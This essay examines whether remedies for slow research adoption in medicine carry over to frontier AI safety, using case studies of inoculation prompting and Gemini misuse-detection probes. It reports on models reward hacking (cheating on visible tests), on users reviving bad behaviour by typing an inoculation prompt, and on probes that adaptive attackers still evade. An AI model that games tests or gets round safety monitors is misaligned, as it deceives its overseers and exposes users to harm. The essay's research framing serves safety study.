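# Where comparisons with medicine, engineering and security break down for frontier AI safety research

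## What is a translational gap, and when does a comparison between fields fail?

A translational gap is a delay or failure in putting a research result into practice. The term comes from medicine, where doctors may leave a treatment unused for years after trials show that it works. Engineers and computer-security specialists have met the same problem. Over the decades, people in these fields have built institutions and practices meant to get results into use, including clinical guidelines, industry consortia, agencies that carry findings to practitioners, and laws under which a regulator decides whether a product may go on sale.

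AI safety research also has a translational gap. Its researchers produce safety methods, which are techniques or procedures for making an AI model safer or finding out whether it is safe. Whether a method does any good depends largely on a few frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for closing the gap between "the state of the art and the state of practice". It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

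People in AI safety already borrow from the older fields. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describes how the safety case came from aerospace, nuclear power and car-making into the policies of leading AI developers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness for ways companies and governments could agree beforehand how to respond when prevention fails. Casper and colleagues want developers to test the mental-health effects of AI products through a cautious, graduated rollout modelled on clinical trials.

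Every such borrowing rests on a comparison between fields. A disanalogy is a difference between two fields that may stop a remedy that works in one from working in the other. Disanalogies are easy to find, because any two fields differ in many ways, but it is hard to tell which of them matter.

### Inventing a treatment and getting it used

Woolf (2008), in *The Meaning of Translational Research and Why It Matters*, explains that medical researchers use the word "translation" for two kinds of work, which a US Institute of Medicine panel had distinguished a few years earlier. The first, called T1, uses new understanding of a disease from the laboratory to develop new ways to diagnose, treat or prevent it, and tests them in humans for the first time. The second, T2, brings the results of clinical studies into everyday practice.

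The two are "alike in name only", in Woolf's phrase. People who invent treatments need molecular biology and well-equipped laboratories, and they struggle to understand disease, recruit patients for trials and satisfy regulators. People who try to get treatments used struggle with habit, organisational inertia and lack of money. Proving that their methods work is also messy, because they study what Woolf calls "moving targets" in clinics they cannot fully control.

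Most US biomedical research funding went to invention, and little went to health services research, which studies how care reaches patients. In 2002, health services research received $787 million of the National Institutes of Health's $22.1 billion budget. Its share of biomedical research funding across federal agencies and foundations together was 1.5%. US patients received only about half of the services recommended by medical experts. Woolf argued that giving aspirin more reliably to the patients who should have it might prevent more strokes than inventing stronger drugs of the same kind, and that the spending pattern was probably causing avoidable deaths.

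He also thought the two-step picture was too simple. Other researchers had already added another step, research in ordinary medical practices, between the clinical trial and routine care. The picture also included only doctors, although employers, school officials, product designers and regulators also decide whether to act on medical evidence. Anyone who makes that decision is called an adopter. In AI safety, the adopters are organisations, mainly frontier developers.

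A similar division appears in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses developers' plans for managing the most serious risks. It suggests two explanations for their weak results, without claiming to have proved either. Weak results on risk governance may reflect an adoption problem, because mature practices exist and companies do not use them. Weak results on risk analysis, such as how much risk to tolerate and how to measure it, could reflect an innovation problem, because nobody may yet have invented a method good enough to adopt. Child safety is fairly clearly an adoption problem. Casper and colleagues call the science there comparatively mature and say that progress is mainly limited by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

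The choice of remedy depends on this distinction, because a guideline can speed up the use of an existing method but can't help a developer who wants to measure a risk and has no sound way to do it.

### The 17-year figure

People most often put the medical gap at 17 years. This is a poor figure, though it appeals to anyone who wants to argue that AI safety cannot wait as long as medicine does. A 2026 study of hospital nurses, *Latent Profile Analysis and Influencing Factors of Clinical Nurses' Evidence-Based Practice Implementation*, repeats it as settled fact, along with the claim that only 14% of research findings ever reach clinical practice.

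Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that estimated the length of delays in health research. Few were comparable. Some researchers measured from the ethics approval of a study, others from the publication of a trial or the synthesis of a compound. The endpoint could be a journal article, a guideline, a marketing approval or a certain number of citations. Only one study, Balas and Boren (2000), measured all the way to implementation. It is a main source of the famous 17-year figure, which Balas and Boren reached by adding up results from separate studies of separate phases. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and including the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

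Two other estimates also came out at 17 years, but they measure different things, so their agreement does not confirm the number. Grant and colleagues traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, and found a delay of 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the remaining three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement may come from the tools, because citation indexes and people's recollections reach back only so far, which limits the delay that a researcher can measure.

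Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, repeated the warning that the three estimates covered different, if overlapping, parts of the process. They chose 11 kinds of event that have a date, such as the recruitment of the first patient, regulatory approval and the first routine use in the UK, and measured the time between them in seven case studies from heart disease and mental health. A newer study by Khan and colleagues, reported in the review *So what?*, measured the time from publication to implementation for five practices in cancer control. The average was 15 years, with 13 for doctors' advice to stop smoking and 21 for mammography. Delays of this order do occur, but the evidence does not support a single figure for medicine, let alone one that could serve as a benchmark for another field. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) were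 still raising the doubt in the title of their paper, *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* Implementation science is the study of how to bring proven practices into regular use.

Longer delays reduce the return on medical research. An earlier estimate for British research on heart disease, co-written by two of the 2011 review's three authors, put the yearly return from better health at 13% with a lag of 10 years, 9% with 17 years and 6% with 25 years. But some delay protects patients, because tests of safety and effectiveness take time, and Morris and colleagues complain that most authors treat every lag as waste. Their own material includes a case where rapid adoption was not a success, in which doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine as a preventive in the treatment of heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective.

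To get a comparable number for AI safety, we must therefore first define when the delay starts and ends. The adoption lag of a safety method is the time from its first publication to its first confirmed use in practice. Both events leave a dated record. A developer may have used the method before anyone outside could confirm it, so this measure can overstate the true delay by an amount that outsiders cannot know.

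In engineering, Edwin Mansfield estimated that about seven years passed between academic research and a product on the market. His study covered US manufactured products from 1975 to 1985 and is one of the 23 papers in the 2011 review. In computer security, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, researchers measure what AI can do in controlled settings and often assume they can inspect the models, while the defenders of real systems must wait for human validation and approval and frequently depend on AI that a vendor controls.

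### How a frontier developer makes a model

The comparison also requires an account of how developers build and release models, since this is the practice that safety researchers hope to change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the making of a general-purpose model into stages, and a safety method can be applied at each one. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data, and can filter out dangerous material as they do so. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers use methods for shaping the model's behaviour. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate this training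 with tests, which can include safety evaluations, until the model meets their specification. Next they build the model into a system, such as a chatbot, and can add filters that block harmful requests or answers. They may deploy the system internally, for the company's own use, or externally, and a cautious developer can release it to progressively larger groups. After release, the company monitors and updates the system, often with further fine-tuning.

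How hard a method is to adopt depends partly on the stage of development it changes. A developer can add an output filter to a finished model, or remove it, without retraining the model. A method that changes pre-training is harder to adopt because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few people outside the developers could try the method at full scale. Yet the early stages may offer stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping someone from retraining a model for harm, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Someone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall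 the copies.

### What makes a difference between fields damaging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source field *S* and a target field *T* share known features *P₁* to *Pₙ*. *S* also has a feature *Q*, so *T* plausibly has *Q* too, or something close to it. Here *S* is medicine, *T* is frontier AI and *Q* might be "guidelines bring research into use".

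John Maynard Keynes introduced the vocabulary for describing analogies in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on it in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the features that both fields are known to share. For example, researchers in both medicine and AI safety publish results that other people must put into practice. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as medicine having many thousands of doctors while frontier AI has a handful of companies. The neutral analogy consists of what is known about the source but still open for the target, and it initially includes the conclusion *Q*. Hesse put the two fields in side-by-side columns of a table. Horizontal relations are similarities between the fields, and vertical relations connect features within one field, especially as cause and effect.

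Counting shared features and differences is a poor way to judge a comparison. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. Similarly, one argument for life on Mars starts from the microbes that biologists have found in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars is the better place to expect life, because cold works against life and the closer likeness in temperature therefore weakens the argument.

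Hesse therefore required a causal link in the source field between the shared features and the conclusion. She also held that an analogy fails if the target lacks an essential property of the source. For example, physicists had explained heat by analogy with a fluid, and on her view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this on the right track but too strict. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that one could call essential, yet a fact about rectangles can still be a good guide to a fact about boxes. Whether a property is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

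Paul Bartha's 2010 theory builds in this dependence through two requirements. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature in question, which he calls prior association. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy to prevent it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which might suggest that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess this analogy, Bartha would write out the proof for rectangles, mark the assumptions it uses, and check whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. Other differences between rectangles and boxes do not matter. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gives a compatible definition in *Analogy* (2025), where an analogy means that the same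 system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

Judges also extend a rule to a new case when the reason for the rule applies there, even if the objects involved are different. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents beforehand. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The lift was more like the crane than the bottle, but the rule depended on whether the injured person had been able to inspect the product.

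The same reasoning applies to remedies. A remedy works in its home field because some condition holds there, so a difference between the fields makes it fail only if frontier AI lacks that condition and has no substitute for it.

The last clause is easy to forget. Guidelines help in medicine partly because thousands of doctors cannot each read the literature. Frontier AI has only a few companies. One with a large research staff can read the papers itself, and a researcher with an important result can approach every company in person. The small number of companies does not show whether this is enough, which is an empirical question.

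The test has two weaknesses, so conclusions drawn from it should be modest. First, it assumes that someone knows why a remedy works in its original field, and often little is known about this. If medical researchers cannot agree on how long their delays are, they can hardly be sure how much any single institution has shortened them. John Norton, a philosopher who rejects all general rules for analogy, would go further, because he thinks each inference rests on local facts that somebody must investigate. Second, an analogy usually shows only that a claim is plausible. A remedy that passes the test is worth a serious trial in AI, but passing does not prove that it will work there.

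### Five remedies and the conditions behind them

Clinical guidelines are slow to make. One study in the 2011 review examined the papers cited in UK guidelines and found a median of eight years between a paper's publication and the guideline, with some papers as much as 49 years old. Guidelines this slow can help only where evidence stays useful for that long. An equivalent for AI would at least have to stay useful for longer than one model generation, the period between a developer's successive main models. Writing one is also most worthwhile when a great many people will read it.

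Intermediary institutes help research findings reach practitioners. One of them, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is meant to spread findings widely and in a form ready for everyday decisions. In 1999 and 2000 it issued 27 grants for putting research into practice. People who want to change a routine need to be able to observe it, and Woolf describes the community and the clinic as the "laboratory" for such work.

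Companies in a consortium share work with their competitors, which they will do for problems where all of them gain. Casper and colleagues believe that research on managing AI risks is often of this kind, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large if safety methods are also part of how companies train their best models.

Trials also take years. US drugs of the 1980s and 1990s took an average of 7.5 years to go from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval. The result is useful because doctors prescribe the same compound that the investigators tested. A trial therefore can't begin until the product exists.

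Approval regulation requires tests and lets a regulator refuse a product based on the results, as drug agencies do. It depends on the power to refuse, which gives a company a reason to run tests it might otherwise skip and to take bad results seriously. A large customer who can refuse to buy, or an insurer who can refuse cover, has a weaker form of this power, so the comparison does not necessarily fail where there is no public regulator.

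| Remedy | What it does in its home field | Condition it depends on | Difference that may remove the condition in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Experts weigh the evidence once and advise a whole profession | Many practitioners; stable evidence | Few adopters; fast model turnover |
| Intermediary institutes | Staff put findings into usable form and help practitioners change their routines | Sight of the practice to be changed | Secret training practices |
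| Industry consortia | Competitors pool their work on a common problem | Problems on which rivals gain by sharing | Safety methods that overlap with trade secrets |
| Trials | Investigators measure a product's effects before its general use | An existing, stable product | Fast model turnover; methods needed before the systems they protect exist |
| Approval regulation | A regulator demands tests and decides on the results | A power to refuse | No regulator like the one for drugs |

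## Are safety methods slow to reach frontier AI developers?

All five remedies are meant to get research into use faster, so borrowing them makes sense only if frontier developers are slow to use safety methods. Some recent cases suggest they are not, since at least two methods went from a research paper into a leading company's models within about a year.

### Inoculation prompting

One of these methods deals with reward hacking, where a model in training scores well without doing the task. For example, a coding model may write a program that only returns the answer a visible test checks for. A model that sees many such examples learns to cheat the same way, and the bad behavior can spread to other tasks. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes how fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples in one domain, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can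 make a model misbehave far outside that domain.

Developers usually respond to flawed training examples by writing better tests or recruiting better human supervisors, which is expensive and gets harder as models improve. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the flawed examples but changed the accompanying instructions. In one experiment, they took coding problems whose sample solutions all cheated and added a request to cheat to each one, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 2 7B, on these examples and then gave it new problems without the request. It cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary instructions. With two of the four wordings they tried, it even did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked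 much worse, so the effect does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

Their explanation is that training mostly teaches a model what it doesn't already do. If the instruction already makes the model cheat, training on examples of cheating changes it little, and the model is less likely to cheat once the instruction is removed. The evidence fits this fairly well. In four of five cases, sentences that made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was the Qwen model, where none of the sentences made the untrained model cheat but some still worked as inoculations.

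Wichers and colleagues found similar benefits in three other experiments. They reduced a review-rating model's reliance on a false link between a restaurant's ambiance and its score, a maths model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, and harassment in a model's replies to Reddit posts. The method could be fragile. In the maths experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as though the user's solution were right, and changing the word "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues listed other limits in a blog post that month. They had tested the method only with fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. Developers also have to know in advance which behaviour to name, and in some cases the trained model complied more readily with harmful requests.

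Eleven people wrote the paper. Two worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the two lead authors were in the company's Fellows research programme. The others came from the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars training programme, Constellation and Redwood Research. The paper came out in early October 2025, at the same time as a paper by Tan and colleagues on the same technique. According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting* (2025), the two groups learned of each other too late to merge their work, so they coordinated the release and used the name that Tan's group had proposed.

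In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes describe the study as an application to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, a setting that Wichers and colleagues had left open. Anthropic then confirmed that it had used the method on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic lists inoculation prompting among its measures against reward hacking and states that it uses the method "in our highest-risk settings". The changelog of the model's *System Card* (2026) dates the risk report to 10 February 2026.

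According to a footnote in the risk report, Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each of its reinforcement-learning tasks from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage a model to seek power or influence. No task it managed to rate scored above 18. The highest-scoring tasks were mathematics problems that came with an inoculation prompt, so the prompts were part of real training tasks.

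This puts the adoption lag at about four months. The true delay was shorter, because Anthropic must have trained Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it that February. The figure also depends on what counts as the first publication. Researchers had already shown that examples of insecure computer code did not cause wider misbehaviour if the prompt asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They also published this in 2025, so counting from then gives a lag of little more than a year at most.

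After Anthropic began using the method, researchers found weaknesses in it. The inoculation prompt is ordinary English, so a user can type it, or something close to it, and bring the bad behaviour back. Africa and Holmes trained three open-weight models on harmful advice and similar material, using a version of the method that mixes in clean examples. When they typed the prompt, 12% to 32% of the answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative. They propose replacing the English prompt with an artificial token that no user can type, which cut the rate to 8% or less. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. These results don't show that Claude has the same weakness, and Anthropic uses the method alongside other measures. But quick adoption can come before anyone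 knows how well a treatment works, as it did with lidocaine in medicine.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind's case concerns a filter that monitors a finished model to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could read every request, but this could double the cost of running the system. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Google DeepMind staff, describes the problems they had to solve before probes were good enough for Gemini, Google's main family of models.

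The simplest kind of probe gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score and takes the average:

*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w**ᵀ**x**ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the request *S*, **x**ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*, and **w** is a list of weights the probe learned from labelled examples. If the result is above a threshold, the system treats the request as an attack.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens works badly on long inputs. Suppose ten malicious tokens in a request score 5 each and all the others score 0. In a request of 50 tokens, the average is 1. If the user hides the same ten tokens in a document of 50,000 tokens, the average falls to 0.001. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and that training on long inputs would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold. They therefore designed the MultiMax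 probe, which uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, so harmless text around the attack no longer dilutes the signal. The probe they eventually selected takes a weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

False alarms were another difficulty. An attacker's request can look much like a network defender's, and somewhat like ordinary programming, so an oversensitive filter would block many legitimate users. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when they chose the threshold. They also trained probes many times from different random starting points and kept the better ones.

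Finally, they combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using it for less than a tenth of requests. One version had lower overall error at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

Kramár and colleagues report that this work informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, multi-turn conversations and known tricks for getting round safeguards remained difficult, and the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their requests to the filter.

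The adoption lag for linear probes could be from zero to ten years, depending on which research one counts from. Alain and Bengio introduced the probes in 2016. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found evidence that probes could detect misuse with little compute. The probe designs that handle long inputs first appeared in the paper that announced the deployment, so counting from that paper gives a lag of zero.

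| Method | Start of the delay | First confirmed use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Paper by Wichers and colleagues, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Linear probes in general | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Gemini, January 2026 | 9 to 10 years |
| Probes for detecting misuse | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini, January 2026 | About a year or less |
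| Probes designed for long inputs | Paper by Kramár and colleagues, January 2026 | Gemini, January 2026 | None |

The ten-year figure includes years when there was no widely used chatbot to protect from misuse, and the figure of zero covers only the last piece of engineering. The lag of about a year is probably the fairest measure, because it starts when someone first had evidence that probes could do this particular job.

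Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known older case, has the same problem. People compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the kind of answer they prefer. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, published an influential version in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. The early experiments used video games and simulated robots, and the large language models that later needed the method did not exist yet, so the five-year gap was not a delay in adoption. The method also made models more useful to customers, so its success is a poor guide to whether developers will adopt methods that only make a model safer.

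### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

The best evidence of a gap comes from company policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

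The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
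| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The ceiling is three times the median, but that gap may overstate how much companies ignore practices their rivals have proved workable. Part of the gap comes from how the ceiling is calculated. If twelve equally careful companies each wrote well about different things, a composite of their best parts would still score higher than any one of them. It is also uncertain whether the best parts are workable. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in model capability, and such a company may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

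The differences between the four areas are more informative than the overall gap, and they are the basis for distinguishing an adoption problem from an innovation problem. Risk governance has a high ceiling but a low median. It includes practices that banks and nuclear operators have had for a long time, such as a senior executive responsible for risk, a board committee and internal audit. Yet the median score for having a risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit. This looks like an adoption problem, since the practices already exist. In risk analysis, even the imaginary best company reaches only 39%, so a mature practice may not exist yet. The ceiling is 74% for security against model theft, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. For measures against losing control of an AI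 system, the median was 6%, and the companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

Low scores across all companies do not prove that a method is missing, however. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for risks that nobody has identified before, and none scored above 10%. Yet the SaferAI researchers point out that methods for open-ended red teaming, where testers look for failures without a fixed list, have been in the literature since at least 2022. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework also included a workstream for adding new categories of risk. The whole industry may therefore be failing to adopt methods that already exist, rather than lacking them.

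These scores also measure public promises, which may differ from practice in either direction. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022 and may still do it, although its framework does not commit it to doing so. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Most importantly for the comparison with medicine, many of the criteria concern management rather than the products of safety research. A company could use both inoculation prompting and probes without improving its score, unless it also promised in its framework to use them.

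### Could existing methods have prevented recent incidents?

In the Singapore Consensus, Casper and colleagues make a stronger claim, that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If this is right, slow adoption is already doing harm. They make the claim in the executive summary without naming the incidents or matching them to methods, so it is best read as the judgement of a well-informed group. The contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, who have no obvious motive to exaggerate their own industry's failures, though they may not have checked every sentence of a long document.

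Casper and colleagues' discussion of particular harms supports the claim more in some areas than in others. The support is strongest for sexual abuse material and for AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. They say that some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards, and they consider the science in this area comparatively mature. But much of the material comes from open-weight models, for which they want new research on safeguards that users cannot remove. Mental health is a mixed case. Some models have encouraged vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans, and Casper and colleagues recommend both established processes, such as incident reporting, and new ways of finding unexpected risks quickly before release. For cyberattacks, they mostly ask for things that do not exist yet, such as harder tests of what models can do and faster ways to repair vulnerable software.

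After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that it had introduced more thorough monitoring and hardened its training and evaluation environments. Neither idea is new, which suggests that existing methods might have helped. But adopting these measures afterwards does not show that they would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic also described the work of removing incentives for bad behaviour as "unsettled science".

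Testing the Singapore claim would require going through a list of incidents and asking, for each one, whether a suitable method was public beforehand, whether it would have worked against that failure, and what the developer would have had to give up to use it. Without the last question, almost any incident would count as preventable, because the developer could have not released the model.

### Why the evidence points both ways

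The fast cases and the framework scores are consistent because they concern different kinds of change. Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to training prompts and, in the experiments, reduced the model's abilities only slightly. Probes do a job that would otherwise need a far more expensive language model. An engineering team can adopt either method while giving up little. A board committee that can overrule the chief executive, or an auditor who reports failures, limits what the company's managers can do, so companies unsurprisingly adopt such measures less readily.

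The methods that were adopted quickly were also developed by people close to those who used them. Everyone who wrote the Gemini paper worked for the company that makes Gemini. Four of the inoculation paper's eleven authors were Anthropic employees or fellows, and Anthropic cites a later study by its own staff when it explains its use of the method. Tan and colleagues published the same idea at the same time, so nobody can tell what Anthropic would have done with only one of the two papers, or whether a paper by another group is enough to change a developer's practice.

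Published successes are a biased sample. A researcher whose method no company uses has no deployment to write about, and a company that tries a method and drops it has little reason to announce this. Secrecy about training hides more cases of both kinds. Two quick adoptions therefore show that a short lag is possible, but not how common it is.

The evidence only partly supports the premise that AI safety has a translational gap like medicine's. Frontier developers can adopt an inexpensive technique from their own researchers within months, which is much shorter than the delays reported in medicine. They appear slow to adopt management practices that restrict the company, or don't adopt them at all, at least judging by what they are willing to promise. There is least evidence about the case that matters most to outside researchers, in which a useful method comes from people with no connection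 to the developer.

### How to measure adoption lag properly

Rather than starting from known successes, a sound study could list every safety method published in certain journals and conferences during one year, before the researchers know what became of any of them, and follow them all. Gradient routing, for instance, should be on such a list whether or not a developer has adopted it. This 2024 technique confines what a model learns from bad examples to parameters that the developer can delete before release, and Africa and Holmes compare their own method with a version of it.

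Somebody also has to judge which methods deserve adoption. Medicine has expert recommendations, which let Woolf report that patients received only about half of the recommended services. AI safety would need something similar, such as a rule that a method counts as worth adopting only after an independent group has reproduced its main result. Inoculation prompting shows why this matters, since its weaknesses were still being discovered months after it went into use.

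The researchers also need rules for choosing the start and end dates. The probe example shows that the start date can change the answer by a decade, so they should fix it in advance, preferably as the date of the first evidence that the method works for the purpose in question. For the end date, they should distinguish between an internal trial, use in one part of training and use across a whole product. Use in "our highest-risk settings" falls somewhere between an internal trial and use across a whole product. They should also record whether the only evidence is the company's own statement or whether an outsider has checked it.

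Many methods will still be unused when the study ends, and leaving them out would badly distort the result. Suppose that researchers follow ten methods for two years. A developer adopts one after 4 months and another after 12, and the other eight remain unused. The average lag of the adopted methods is 8 months, which sounds quick, although four fifths of the methods have gone nowhere. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they deal with it by estimating the share of patients who survive past each point in time. The standard formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is

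*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of methods still unused just before the *i*-th adoption date, *d*ᵢ is the number adopted on that date, and the product covers all adoption dates up to time *t*. In the example, the unused share is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 after 4 months and 0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.8 after 12 months, where it stays. The typical lag is therefore longer than two years, but by an unknown amount. If a company adopted a method secretly, the method would count as unused, so the estimate would tend to overstate delays.

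The researchers should also record a separate adoption date for each company. A safeguard in one company's model does not help users of another's, just as patients benefit from a treatment only when their own doctor uses it. The records should include when a company gives up a practice, too. SaferAI found that both xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks during 2025. For example, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outsiders access to unredacted publications.

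The study should also record where the researchers who created each method worked and how much the method costs to use. Researchers could then compare methods of similar cost and quality from inside and outside the AI companies. If companies adopt outside methods just as quickly, institutes that carry findings to developers could speed up adoption very little, and the effort would be better spent on the costly practices that companies avoid no matter who proposes them.

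## What changes when only a few companies can adopt a method?

Medicine's remedies for slow adoption make use of its very large number of adopters. Writing clinical guidelines is most worthwhile when a profession is large. An institute that helps clinics change their routines can try an approach in twenty clinics, leave another twenty alone and compare the results. A treatment can also help patients without every doctor adopting it. If half of all doctors give their heart patients aspirin, about half of all heart patients benefit, and other doctors' refusal doesn't harm them.

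Only about half a dozen companies can adopt a method for frontier AI, though the number depends on which companies count as frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the state's frontier AI law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The usual mathematical models of adoption are of little help with so few companies.

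### The Bass diffusion model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed what became the standard equation for the spread of a new product:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *qN*/*M*)(*M* − *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who have adopted the product by time *t*, and *M* is the number who will eventually adopt it, so *M* − *N* have yet to do so. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which people adopt on their own or because of outside influences such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence others, and the equation multiplies it by their share, *N*/*M*. At first almost nobody has adopted, so growth depends on *p*. Imitation then speeds up growth until few people are left to adopt. If *q* is larger than *p*, total adoption follows an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at time ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*). Researchers who later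 compared many products found averages near *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 per year, which put the fastest growth about six years after launch.

Bass treated *N* as a continuous quantity. That is reasonable for 10,000 doctors, but with six companies each adoption moves the share by 17 percentage points. A version better suited to small numbers gives each company that has not yet adopted a yearly adoption rate of *p* + *qN*/*M*. With *p* = 0.03, the rate of first adoption among six companies is 0.18 per year, so the average wait is 5.6 years, with a 90% chance that the wait falls between about three months and 17 years. Among 10,000 doctors with the same *p*, the average wait for the first adopter is just over a day.

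The equation also treats all adopters as alike. This causes little error when there are many adopters, because their differences average out, but six companies with different products, managers and finances are too few for that. Anyone who wants to know whether they will use a safety method would learn more by asking each company what obstacles it faces than by estimating *p* and *q*.

### Average coverage and the least careful developer

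Suppose that each of six developers adopts a method with probability 0.8. On average, 80% of them adopt it, but if they decide independently, the probability that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For an 80% chance of full adoption, each developer would have to adopt the method with a probability of about 96%.

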